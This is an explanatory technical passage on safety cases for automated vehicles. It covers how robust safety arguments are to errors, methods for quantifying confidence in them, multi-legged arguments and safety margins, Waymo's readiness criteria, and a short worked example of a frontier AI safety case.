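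Frames from one recording are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted recorded sequences instead of frames, neither dataset was large enough to show that any target had been met. By the same reasoning, the 1,479 ordinary frames in the ISCaP study may amount to far fewer independent observations, and the study's margin on the miss rate may be too small.

### Later versions

*STEAM & MoSAFE*, by Krzysztof Czarnecki and Hiroshi Kuwajima, who also co-wrote ISCaP, extends the idea from perception to other components and to the whole vehicle. Their method starts from a hazardous behaviour, such as an interruption in braking, and works backwards through the planning software and the tracker to find which detector errors could cause it. It also links the length of an interruption to the severity of the crash.

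They checked the method in a detailed simulator with a real ADS. Their model predicted that 16 missed frames would be safe. In 100 simulated runs for each number of misses, 23 misses caused no crashes, 24 caused a crash in 17% of runs, and 27 caused one every time. The prediction was conservative, mainly because they assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever it failed to detect the obstacle. These results support the kind of analysis behind ISCaP's 14 misses, but not the miss rates or the assumption of independence.

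*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applies ISCaP's stopped-car case to a camera detector and a more varied set of driving images. Its bound is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, over 2,000 times the original figure. The paper uses the single-frame miss rate, about 0.23, as the pattern rate, and describes the assumption that every miss leads to a crash as conservative. But an approach contains many frames, and by ISCaP's binomial formula a miss rate of 0.23 gives a pattern rate of about 0.4, so the shortcut lowers the bound. The paper also simply assumes that it covers all the relevant hazardous patterns.

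*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* likewise models perception failures at the component level and quantifies the uncertainty in failure rates estimated from limited data. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derived requirements for an aircraft system that warns taxiing pilots of no-entry signs. He started from a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight on failures due to missed signs, and used a window of 12 images to derive the acceptable probability of missing a sign in a single image.

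All these methods need a point inside the system where engineers can compare a component's output with the correct answer. *STEAM & MoSAFE* acknowledges that its backward reasoning does not work for systems that consist mainly of neural networks, because engineers cannot fully specify what the signals passed between their parts mean. A developer such as Wayve, whose single network performs the whole driving task, could still analyse hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, but could not derive a limit on missed frames this way.

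## What it means for a safety argument to be robust

A single wrong miss rate can undermine the stopped-car calculation. Engineers can test any safety argument for this kind of weakness by supposing that one part is wrong and asking what support remains for the top claim.

To put this exactly, let A be an argument for a top claim T, and let X be a set of errors in A. Cross out every claim, argument step and item of evidence that the errors spoil, along with everything that depended on them, and call the rest A − X. Then

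A is robust against X if A − X still supports T to the standard that the safety case sets.

An argument is robust against single errors if it still supports its conclusion when any one part of it is wrong. Hardly any arguments meet this standard, since a mistake in the definition of the ODD, for example, would affect everything that depends on it. Robustness, like completeness, is therefore relative, and a developer who claims it should name the errors that the argument can tolerate.

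### Three kinds of error

Suppose again that Dunmere's engineers discover that the simulator overstates tyre grip on wet roads. If the cars cannot stop in time in the rain, then C2, the claim that the ADS controls the behavioural hazards, is false. If they leave such long gaps that they would stop in time anyway, C2 is true and only its evidence is weak. At first nobody knows which is the case, and T loses the same support either way. But Dunmere has to change the cars or stop driving in the rain if C2 is false, whereas it only needs better tests if C2 is true.

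An argument step can be faulty even when every sub-claim is true and has good evidence. For example, Dunmere's hardware and operations teams made conflicting assumptions about recovery crews. Neither team would find a mistake in its own evidence, because the mistake is in the side-claim that C1 to C4 are enough.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters (reasons part of an argument might fail) along similar lines. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence for the claim, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim.

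The top claim can still be true when a sub-claim is false. For example, Dunmere's cars might skid in one rare kind of encounter and still meet the limit on injury crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that concluding the top claim is false would be a fallacy, known as denying the antecedent. If C1 to C4 together imply T, and C2 is false, T may be true or false. Under their rules for checking an argument, a claim can be true, false or unsupported, and a claim with a false sub-claim becomes unsupported.

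### How many errors it takes

A second measure of robustness is the size of the smallest set of errors that removes all support for T. Engineers similarly search a hardware fault tree for the smallest combination of failures that causes an accident.

If claim T needs all its sub-claims, a single failed sub-claim is enough to undermine it, however many sub-claims there are and however good their evidence is. At Dunmere, a flaw in the simulator would be enough. If Dunmere can also cite a driving record that supports T independently of the simulator, it would take two failures to undermine T.

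The two measures can give different results. Three injury crashes in ten million kilometres would meet Dunmere's criterion without the simulator, but three in five million would not, because the 95% upper limit on the crash rate would be 1.55 per million kilometres. With the shorter record, the argument fails the test for single errors, even though it takes two errors to remove all support for T.

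Engineers have to count the causes of error, not the claims they affect. The flaw in the simulator undermines many claims about driving in the rain, but it is one error. The count also doesn't measure how likely the errors are. An argument with a single weak point that has a 0.1% chance of being wrong may deserve more trust than one that fails only when two independent supports are both wrong. If each support has a 20% chance of being wrong, both will be wrong 4% of the time.

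### Ten sub-claims at 95% confidence

Suppose T needs ten sub-claims, and engineers are 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, so that learning about one would not change anyone's confidence in the others, the probability that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If the 10 sub-claims are not independent, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 50%. Each has a 5% chance of being false, and the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of these chances, 10 × 5% = 50%. It reaches 50% only if no two sub-claims are ever false together, because any overlap would lower it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation the sum of doubts.

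| Sub-claims needed | All true, if independent | All true, worst case | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 80% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 120 | 0.2% | 0% | 99.96% |

Dependence can also raise the probability of the conjunction. If a single mistake would make all ten sub-claims false, and nothing else could make any of them false, the probability that all ten are true is 95%. An argument that depends entirely on one simulator can therefore score higher than an argument with ten separate sources of evidence. If T needs all ten sub-claims, though, one error defeats either argument. The probability of the conjunction reflects how likely an error is, not how much support would survive it.

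### Why a low figure does not show danger

The 60% is not the probability that the service is safe. The ten sub-claims are together sufficient for T, but T may be true without them. If the argument step is sound,

P(T) = P(all true) + P(T | some false) × P(some false).

If T were true in 90% of the cases in which some sub-claim is false, P(T) would be 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.96. However, engineers rarely know this percentage, and the argument gives them no reason to choose 90% over 20%. A low probability that all the sub-claims are true therefore means that the argument justifies little confidence in T, which may be a good reason to delay deployment but is not evidence that the cars are dangerous.

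Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, makes a related point about faults. A faulty system fails only when circumstances trigger one of its faults, so its probability of failure on a given demand is

p(fails | faulty) × (1 − p(fault-free)).

Rushby suggests that early nuclear regulators in effect assumed that a protection system was faulty, and required enough random testing to show that it would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If they had accepted 90% confidence that the system had no faults, they could have reached the same overall figure with much less testing, enough to show a failure rate below one in 100.

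This reasoning is harder to apply to driving. A detector that misses 5% of frames always has faults in the ordinary sense, so Dunmere would have to define a fault statistically, for example as a crash rate above its limit.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that does not require a fault-free system:

R = p × R₁ + (1 − p) × R₂,

where p is the confidence that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk without it. Suppose p is 60%, and Dunmere expects 0.5 injury crashes per million kilometres if its argument is correct and 1.5 if not. The expected rate is then 0.9, which is within the limit. But there is still a 40% chance that the rate is 1.5, so a regulator who wants 95% confidence that the fleet meets the limit should not accept this average.

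### Confidence in a frontier AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify a safety case for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). They expanded one fragment of a published template for arguing that a model is unable to help cyberattackers. The fragment's main claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

Following Assurance 2.0, they began with the logic of the fragment and wrote a side-claim for each step. They then assigned each claim at the bottom a probability given its evidence, and combined these probabilities step by step up to the main claim.

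Some of the bottom claims are forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. To estimate such probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing each other's answers. They replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, and gave each a role such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. They tried the panel on 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, then asked it about eight defeaters from the template. It rated seven of them 62% to 73% likely to be sustained.

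For the seven-day claim, however, they used assumed probabilities to illustrate the calculation.

| Sub-claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in its side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A further side-claim, that no time passes between the three activities, has a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying all the confidences gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a lower bound of zero. For this small fragment to reach 95% by either method, each of the seven components would need a confidence of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect that to be very hard to achieve, and a whole safety case would require even more.

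They caution that these results apply to a structure whose claims are all necessary and independent. Supporting one claim with several different sub-arguments might give a better result. They also observe that a more thorough safety case tends to score lower under these methods, because each additional claim adds some doubt.

The calculation was more useful for comparisons. Barrett and colleagues supposed that refuting a doubt about detection would raise the 0.6 in the table to 0.85, which would raise the overall figure from 0.17 to 0.25. They supposed that refuting a doubt about the shutdown would raise the 0.8 to 0.9, which would raise the overall figure only to 0.20. All else being equal, a team with limited time should look into detection first.

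Barrett and colleagues had worried that the three activities were not independent, since they might share staff and budgets. Bloomfield and Rushby, who later reworked the example, reply that multiplying the probabilities is exactly right because each sub-claim already assumes the success of the one before it. (Their figure of 21.8% leaves out the final side-claim.) But the product gives only the chance that all three activities meet their own deadlines. If detection took two days and revision took three, the model could still be offline within a week, so the main claim is more likely to be true than the product suggests.

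### The dispute over numbers

People who want to calculate confidence through an argument hope to find its weak points, compare it with alternatives and decide how much assurance is enough for a given level of risk. Bloomfield and Rushby add that words can mislead too, as when officials had different ideas of what a "fair chance" of success meant before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Bloomfield and Rushby also give an example against relying on numbers, in which managers of the space shuttle Challenger trusted numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about how its seals would behave in the cold.

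*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a review done for NASA, covers twelve techniques. Five use Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one statement depends on others. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which separate uncertainty about a claim from disbelief in it. The remaining one takes weighted averages.

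Most of the proposals came with a worked example but no test of whether the results could be trusted. Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical assessments. In one, 31 master's students judged the strength of sample argument steps, but the researchers used the same answers to set the technique's parameters and to check its accuracy. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that a technique would make assessments more accurate, though Graydon and Holloway doubt that the experts could know this.

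They then looked for cases in which each technique gives an implausible result, and found them for nine of the twelve. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable. They kept each technique's original weights and rules where they could, so that nobody could blame the results on misuse.

In one counterexample, a technique based on Dempster–Shafer theory rated the support for an argument's main claim at 0.80 when there was good evidence for all 21 hazards it covered. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, and the rating fell only to 0.77, which the technique still treated as acceptable. They found similar masking in six techniques. The weakened argument gives almost no reason to think that the hazard is under control, so the small change in the rating is not a sign of robustness.

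Next, they relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. The rating dropped from 0.77 to 0.08. Three techniques were sensitive in this way. At Dunmere, confidence in the service would then depend on how finely the engineers had divided the hazards in the log.

In another counterexample, a technique based on Bayesian networks gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when confidence in the completeness of its hazard list was 85%. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in completeness to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. A questionnaire-based technique could give top marks to a hazard log written by one incompetent engineer and checked by another, because its questions covered whether information about their competence existed, not whether they were competent.

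Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids these results because assessors must judge an argument logically sound before they calculate anything, and would reject one with a worthless sub-claim at that stage. Assessors also multiply by their confidence in the side-claim, so doubts about the hazard list lower the result proportionally. In the example about completeness, 90% confidence in the sub-claims and 85% in the list would give 76.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the counterexample about relabelling hazards contrived, because hazards usually divide naturally and confidence in each part would change with the division.

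Their answer on completeness is convincing. Their answer on masking works for a worthless sub-claim, but it relies on the assessors, rather than the calculation, to catch the problem. Their answer on relabelling depends on the weights. If a hazard with half the total weight is split into ten smaller hazards with a twentieth each, and confidence in each part stays the same, a weighted average does not change. With equal weights it can change a great deal, and somebody has to justify the weights.

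Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and the sum of doubts for general use, but no longer do. Both methods give very low figures for large arguments, and removing a whole branch with its evidence raises the result. They now choose a formula according to how the sub-claims are related. The choice makes a large difference to the result for three sub-claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

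| Relation between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before (with conditional confidence of 89% and 95% in the later two) | Chain of conditional probabilities | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the concerns | Average weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
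| Each addresses the whole claim, with complete overlap | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each addresses the whole claim, with independent doubts | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

When the sub-claims are about different hazards, their weighted average can be higher than the probability that every hazard is controlled. Suppose Dunmere had 20 equally weighted hazards, with 95% confidence that it controls each of 19 and 75% confidence that it controls the last. The average is 94%, but the probability that it controls all 20 cannot exceed 75%, the figure for the weakest. The average could be the probability that the cars will cope with the next hazard they meet, if each is equally likely to come next. A safety case that is meant to show that every hazard is controlled needs the probability for all 20.

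Even a method with no known counterexamples might produce numbers with no predictive value. Graydon and Holloway ask for evidence that different analysts reach similar results, that acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Agreement alone is not enough, because a technique that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable. For the same reason, Barrett and colleagues' panel of language models may not be accurate even though its estimates for each defeater varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points over ten runs.

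Many practitioners are also sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves write in their 2024 paper that the absolute values "carry little significance" and recommend using them to compare arguments.

### Indefeasibility

Bloomfield and Rushby's main standard for an argument is indefeasibility, which is qualitative. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes it from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. An argument is indefeasible if its authors have dealt with doubts and objections so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. They can stop work on the argument when it meets this standard.

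A safety argument can be robust even if its authors leave a doubt unresolved, as long as they show that the risk from it is small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish doubts that are negligible even in large numbers from minor ones that could add up. For example, ten warnings from a program that checks software might be tolerable even if a hundred would not be. If a single doubt carries too much risk, the authors must eliminate or mitigate it.

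Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. Part of their assessment is a check on how much each item of evidence contributes. One measure, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares confidence in a claim before and after seeing the evidence:

log [P(claim | evidence) / P(claim)].

If Dunmere's engineers were 94% confident in C2 before they ran any simulations and 95% confident afterwards, the measure is close to zero. Their confidence would hardly fall if the simulator proved faulty, but only because they never relied on it. A robust argument must still have adequate evidence after an error, and the engineers' prior belief is not evidence.

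Robustness limits the damage when engineers wrongly conclude that an argument is indefeasible. They would not need robustness if they could be certain that no remaining error could change the decision, but they can only judge whether credible doubts remain. Before anyone noticed the error in tyre grip, for example, Dunmere's engineers might have honestly concluded that they had answered every reasonable objection to the simulator.

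It does not replace resolving doubts, however. Suppose Dunmere has both the simulator evidence and a driving record, but its engineers are unsure about wet-road grip in the simulator and know that the record contains no winter driving. Either source could support T if the other failed, but the engineers already know of a reason why each might fail, and both reasons concern bad weather. They should resolve those doubts before relying on the two sources to back each other up.

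Even when two sub-claims support a parent claim in different ways, Bloomfield and Rushby require assessors to find both sound, so Assurance 2.0 does not give an argument automatic credit for such a backup. If the simulator failed, T would become unsupported whether or not Dunmere also had a driving record. The record would make the argument much easier to repair, because the engineers could remove the simulator evidence and defend a new side-claim that the record is enough. Without the record, they would have to find new evidence for T before they could rely on the argument again.

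## Ways of building an argument that survives an error

Dunmere's driving record could serve as a second leg, a separate line of argument for the same claim. Adding a leg is one of five common ways to help an argument survive an error, and each works for a different kind of error.

| Strategy | Error it tolerates | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate legs for one claim | Any error confined to one leg, including a false sub-claim | An error in something both legs rely on |
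| Diverse evidence for one sub-claim | Weak evidence from one source | The sub-claim being false |
| Safety margin | A number that is somewhat wrong | An error larger than the margin |
| Weaker claim | Evidence that falls short of a stronger claim | A claim too weak to support its parent |
| Independent safeguards in the vehicle | A false claim about one safeguard | A situation in which both safeguards fail |

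### Two legs for one claim

A second argument is a backup only if it could support the claim without the first. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes such "alternative" arguments from "complementary" ones, which each cover part of the claim. Dunmere's four sub-claims are complementary, so the top claim loses its support if any of them fails. Dunmere's simulations and driving record could be alternatives.

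Engineers used multi-legged arguments, which support the same claim with two or more separate arguments, or legs, before there was a formal theory of them. A British defence standard suggested one leg based on logical proof and another on statistical testing, and the safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station used two legs for the software of its main protection system. Bloomfield and Littlewood began a formal theory in *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003) and set it out again in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004).

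They separate two weaknesses of a leg. Its assumptions may be false, with probability p. Even if they are true, the evidence leaves some probability α that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Littlewood assume the worst, which is that the claim is false whenever the assumptions are. The doubt that remains with one leg is then at most

p + (1 − p)α.

With two similar legs, let r be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. The doubt is at most

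r + (1 − r)α.

This formula is conservative because it gives two good legs no more credit than one. The table shows the results when p and α are both 10%.

| Legs | r | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One leg | | 81% |
| Two legs whose assumptions always fail together | 10% | 81% |
| Two legs with some dependence | 5% | 85.5% |
| Two legs with independent assumptions | 1% | 89.1% |
| Two legs whose assumptions never fail together | 0% | 90% |

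A less cautious version treats the claim as certain when both legs are good. Independent legs then give 97.2%.

The formulas can also be used to compare adding a leg with collecting more evidence for an existing one. Reducing α from 10% to 1% in a single leg raises confidence to 89.1%, the same as adding an independent leg. If the evidence is a driving record without crashes, this reduction takes only twice the distance. But further driving could not raise confidence above 90%, because the assumptions would still have a 10% chance of being false. With two independent legs and α at 1%, confidence reaches 98%.

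Combining argument legs of different kinds can give more confidence than combining similar ones. In another of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, a testing leg gives 81% confidence and a proof that the software has no faults gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent. The evidence from the two legs is still linked, because a single failure in testing would refute the proof.

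Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that independence is realistic. Engineers who learn that their tests did not represent real use have reason to wonder whether they also misunderstood other things, including the specification that the proof relies on. Even physicists, who check each other's work worldwide, overestimated for more than a century how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light.

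### Legs that share a scenario catalogue

Suppose Dunmere has a simulation leg and a road testing leg, and each has a 10% chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, both legs are faulty with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Now suppose that both teams take their scenarios from one catalogue, which has a 5% chance of being inadequate. If it is, both legs are faulty. Let u be the probability that a leg has a fault of its own. Each leg is still sound 90% of the time, so

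0.95 × (1 − u) = 0.90, which gives u ≈ 0.053.

Both legs are faulty if the catalogue is inadequate, or if it is adequate and each leg has a fault of its own:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053.

The chance that both legs are faulty is therefore about 5.3%, over five times what it would be if the legs were independent. If an engineer learns that the simulation leg is faulty, but not why, the chance that the road testing leg is faulty too is 53%, compared with 10% for independent legs.

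A shared catalogue could omit a case like the police officer at the dark junction. If it had no entry for hand signals, the simulation team would never simulate them, and the road testing team would never ask an actor in uniform to direct a test car. Both teams would report success, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

Most of the obvious improvements would hardly help:

| Change | Chance that every leg is faulty |
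|---|---|
| No change | 5.3% |
| Halve the chance of a fault peculiar to each leg | 5.1% |
| Add a third leg that uses the same catalogue | 5.0% |
| Halve the chance that the catalogue is inadequate | 2.8% |
| Add a third leg, independent of the others, with a 10% chance of being faulty | 0.5% |

Dunmere could make the road testing leg less dependent on the catalogue by driving ordinary taxi trips chosen at random, because a test vehicle might then meet an officer even if the catalogue doesn't mention one. This would take much more driving, since a test driver can stage a rare encounter fifty times in a day but might wait years to meet it in traffic.

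### A second leg that lowers confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines the combination of testing and proof in more detail. The argument it studies supports the claim that a protection system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The testing leg relies on an oracle, the means of deciding whether each test result is correct. The verification leg is a proof that the software meets its specification, so it relies on the specification being correct. The paper pessimistically assumes that a faulty oracle never reports a failure, and that any software passes verification against a faulty specification.

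In one example, each leg of the argument alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. This is a large improvement, but if the two doubts were independent, multiplying them would give 1.4%.

The doubt that remains after both legs succeed depends heavily on whether the oracle and the specification tend to be wrong together. In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. If an assessor believes the oracle is always right in those cases, the remaining doubt is 0.02%. If the assessor believes it is always wrong in those cases, the same evidence leaves a doubt of 9.8%, over 400 times as high.

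Littlewood and Wright also found that adding a successful second leg to an argument can reduce confidence in its claim. In their example, confidence starts at 80%. Successful verification alone would raise it to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. Both together raise it to only 96.7%, so adding the verification leg to the testing leg multiplies the doubt by almost 90.

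The reason is that passing verification makes a wrong specification more likely, raising its probability from 0.04% to 3.7%. Software that is good enough to meet the claim can still contain a rare fault. Such software would almost certainly fail verification against a correct specification, but it would always pass against a wrong one. In this example a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, so the 10,006 tests also lose much of their value.

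Something similar could happen at Dunmere. Suppose the road tests have left its engineers 99% sure of the top claim if the catalogue is adequate and 60% sure if it is too easy, which they think has a 5% chance. Overall they are 97% sure. A laboratory then runs the cars through the same catalogue, and they pass every scenario. The engineers had expected a perfect score only 10% of the time from an adequate catalogue, but always from one that is too easy. The chance that the catalogue is too easy rises to

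0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 34%.

Even if the perfect score makes them certain of the claim given an adequate catalogue, their overall confidence drops to 86%.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens with real experts and real systems. Some numbers in their example are odd, such as the near certainty at the outset that the specification is correct. They also could not produce the reverse effect, in which adding a supportive testing leg to a supportive verification leg lowers confidence, and they suspect that their model rules it out. The modest practical lesson is that before counting a success as a new leg, engineers should ask how likely it would have been if their shared assumptions were wrong.

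### Diverse evidence for one sub-claim

A developer can also collect several kinds of evidence for a single sub-claim. This takes less work than adding a whole leg, but protects against less. If Dunmere checks braking in the rain in the simulator and on a wet test track, the sub-claim can survive a flaw in the simulator. But if the cars do brake too late, more evidence will only reveal that the sub-claim is false, and everything that depends on it will still lose support.

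In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) compared two sources of evidence by testing a self-driving golf cart in a virtual environment and on rollers in a laboratory, where a printed panel stood in for the car ahead. The laboratory tests exposed several problems that had not appeared in the simulator. The lidar, which was meant to cover the camera's blind spot, sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there. After a single braking command, the cart could not speed up again until it had stopped completely. The image recognition network often classified the printed car as a bed.

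The blank space around the printed car probably caused that last mistake, so it may reflect the laboratory setup more than the cart. The simulator also had flaws. It ran so slowly that the team gave it only a narrow forward section of the lidar data, and its timing varied so much that they could not repeat a test exactly. When two sources disagree, engineers learn that at least one needs attention, but they must still find out which.

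### Margins and weaker claims

Dunmere's limit is one injury crash per million kilometres. If its engineers can show a rate of 0.5, the claim still holds if correcting an error less than doubles that rate. The margin needed depends on how sensitive the calculation is to errors. In the stopped-car example, doubling the miss rate in ordinary scenes multiplied the final bound by about 120, so even a tenfold margin would not have been enough.

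Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculated how much certainty a margin can replace. Suppose a system must fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. Engineers who have some doubt about this often aim for a tenfold better figure, one in 10,000, and treat the original claim as practically certain. Let y be the failure probability they claim and x their doubt about that claim. In the worst case the system always fails if the claim is false, so its probability of failure can be as high as

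x + y − xy.

If y is 0.0001, x must be below about 0.0009 to keep the total below 0.001. The engineers would need 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim, so the margin helps them very little.

A safety margin is more useful if the developer can also limit how high the crash rate would be if its argument failed. Suppose Dunmere argues for 0.5 injury crashes per million kilometres and can show that the rate would be at most 5 if that argument failed. If x is the probability that the argument fails, the expected rate stays below 1.0 as long as 0.5(1 − x) + 5x < 1, so 89% confidence in the argument is enough. If the rate could be as high as 50, Dunmere would need 99% confidence. A regulator may not be satisfied with a limit on the expected rate alone, and the upper limit needs evidence too. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright warn that such limits are harder to defend than a worst-case assumption.

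Making a weaker claim has a similar effect. In one of their examples, an assessor's best guess is that a system fails on 0.3% of demands, but the assessor is very unsure. The assessor is 67% confident that the true figure is below 1%, and 99.9% confident that it is below 10%. At Sizewell B, doubts about how the software had been developed led to a claim ten times weaker. Barrett and colleagues describe the same choice for frontier AI, where a developer can claim that a model poses no cyber risk, or claim with more confidence that harm above a stated size is unlikely.

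A weaker claim is useful only if it still supports its parent claim. Dunmere cannot raise its limit to two injury crashes per million kilometres and keep its acceptance criterion, but it can narrow the scope. Suppose its cars have driven five million kilometres with three injury crashes, which is too little evidence to support the claim for the whole city. If 3.2 million of those kilometres were on streets with a 30 km/h limit, and none of the crashes happened there, the 95% upper bound for those streets is 0.94 injury crashes per million kilometres. Dunmere could open a service on those streets alone. But it would have to choose this subset before looking at the results, because almost any record contains some group of streets without crashes.

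Sub-claims can also be weaker. To avoid a collision, a car may only need to detect that something large is in its path, not identify it correctly. An argument that claims only detection still holds despite many classification errors. It would not have helped at the dark junction, where the car detected the officer but also needed to recognise him as an officer.

### Independent safeguards in the vehicle

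Many automated vehicles have backup safeguards, such as a lidar that can trigger the brakes if the camera system misses an obstacle. A safety argument can claim that either system would prevent the crash on its own. If the claim about the camera proves false, the claim about the lidar still supports the argument.

If two safeguards each fail once in 10,000 encounters and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues reviewed experiments with ordinary software that suggest a much smaller gain. On average, adding a second, separately written program made failure 10 to 100 times rarer. At that rate, both safeguards would fail together between once in 100,000 and once in a million encounters. One explanation is that some problems are inherently hard, so separate teams make similar mistakes on them.

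If a safeguard uses machine learning, a claim about how often it fails together with another safeguard may need new evidence after every retraining. The same project retrained a neural network that sorts computer network traffic into normal sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but of the 170,603 test sessions, the retrained network got 784 wrong that the original had got right. The equivalent in a car would be a camera network that improves on average but no longer detects the few objects that the lidar misses. The project did not observe this in a vehicle, but had no evidence to rule it out.

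The first part of the project's report recommends safety monitors to reduce how much developers must trust a learned component, and advises them not to assume that failures are independent.

A safety argument based on redundant hardware can still fail because of a single error. If Dunmere tests both safeguards in one simulator that makes wet obstacles too easy to detect, the argument loses its evidence for both, although both may well work in the car.

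### Waymo's twelve readiness criteria

Waymo reviews each new release of its driving system against the twelve criteria that Favarò and colleagues set out in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. It considers the results together because no single method is enough.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | Inputs and links to other criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse | Safety analyses |
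| 2. Cybersecurity | How feasible and how harmful attacks would be | Known vulnerabilities and active events |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its requirements | Feedback from other methods; larger risks pass to criterion 11 |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that others start | Groups of scenarios; a model of driver behaviour |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | Real and simulated events; human crash rates |
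| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slowing | Target rates; effect on predicted collisions |
| 7. Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules | Scenarios; road monitoring or simulated driving |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and others | Events from all the criteria |
| 9. High severity | Scenarios that could cause serious injury | Coverage and predicted performance |
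| 10. Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each bug | Road driving and simulation |
| 11. Risk management | Missing or inadequate requirements | Observed or simulated behaviour |
| 12. Field safety | New risks during operation | Monitoring of the fleet |

Many of these criteria address different risks, so good results in collision avoidance testing could not make up for a failed cybersecurity review. One criterion can compensate for an error in another only where they overlap. For example, collision avoidance testing and predicted collision risk both address conflicts that other road users start. They use different benchmarks, so an unsuitable benchmark in one need not affect the other.

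The inputs are less separate, because the descriptions of criteria 5, 7, 10 and 11 all mention simulation, and criterion 8 reuses events from the rest. If simulated pedestrians jumped out of the way more readily than real ones, several results could look too good at once. Favarò and colleagues do not state how many simulators Waymo uses or how it allows for shared errors. Road data would be a check on the simulations, but some of it comes from earlier software releases, so it supports a claim about the new release only where the two behave alike.

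Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results. No criterion formally takes priority, and a steering committee and then a safety board weigh all of them together. A single event can block a release, and has done so. This flexibility lets experts notice that two good results depend on the same data, but an outsider cannot remove one result and determine whether the remaining eleven would still justify the release.

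Waymo also takes some precautions against errors in judgement. The people who write its safety case are separate from those who run the methods, and another internal reviewer checks the case for bias. Managers can also introduce a release gradually and spread its mileage across cities according to how well they understand each one. Gradual release limits the harm if the system is not safe, but it does not add support for the claim that the system is safe.

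### Positive Trust Balance

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, by Koopman and Michael Wagner, notes that developers can resolve some doubts only by deploying. It proposes that they deploy when they have good reason to expect acceptable safety, even though the margin of error still includes unacceptable outcomes, provided they monitor the cars closely and correct problems early. The approach combines validation, engineering rigour, feedback from operation, and safety culture.

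Koopman and Wagner illustrate validation with a hypothetical programme of 10 billion simulated miles. The developer builds the simulations from 100 million miles of recorded driving and checks them with 10 million miles of road tests. These three sources of evidence are not independent legs of the argument, because the simulations have the same gaps as the recordings.

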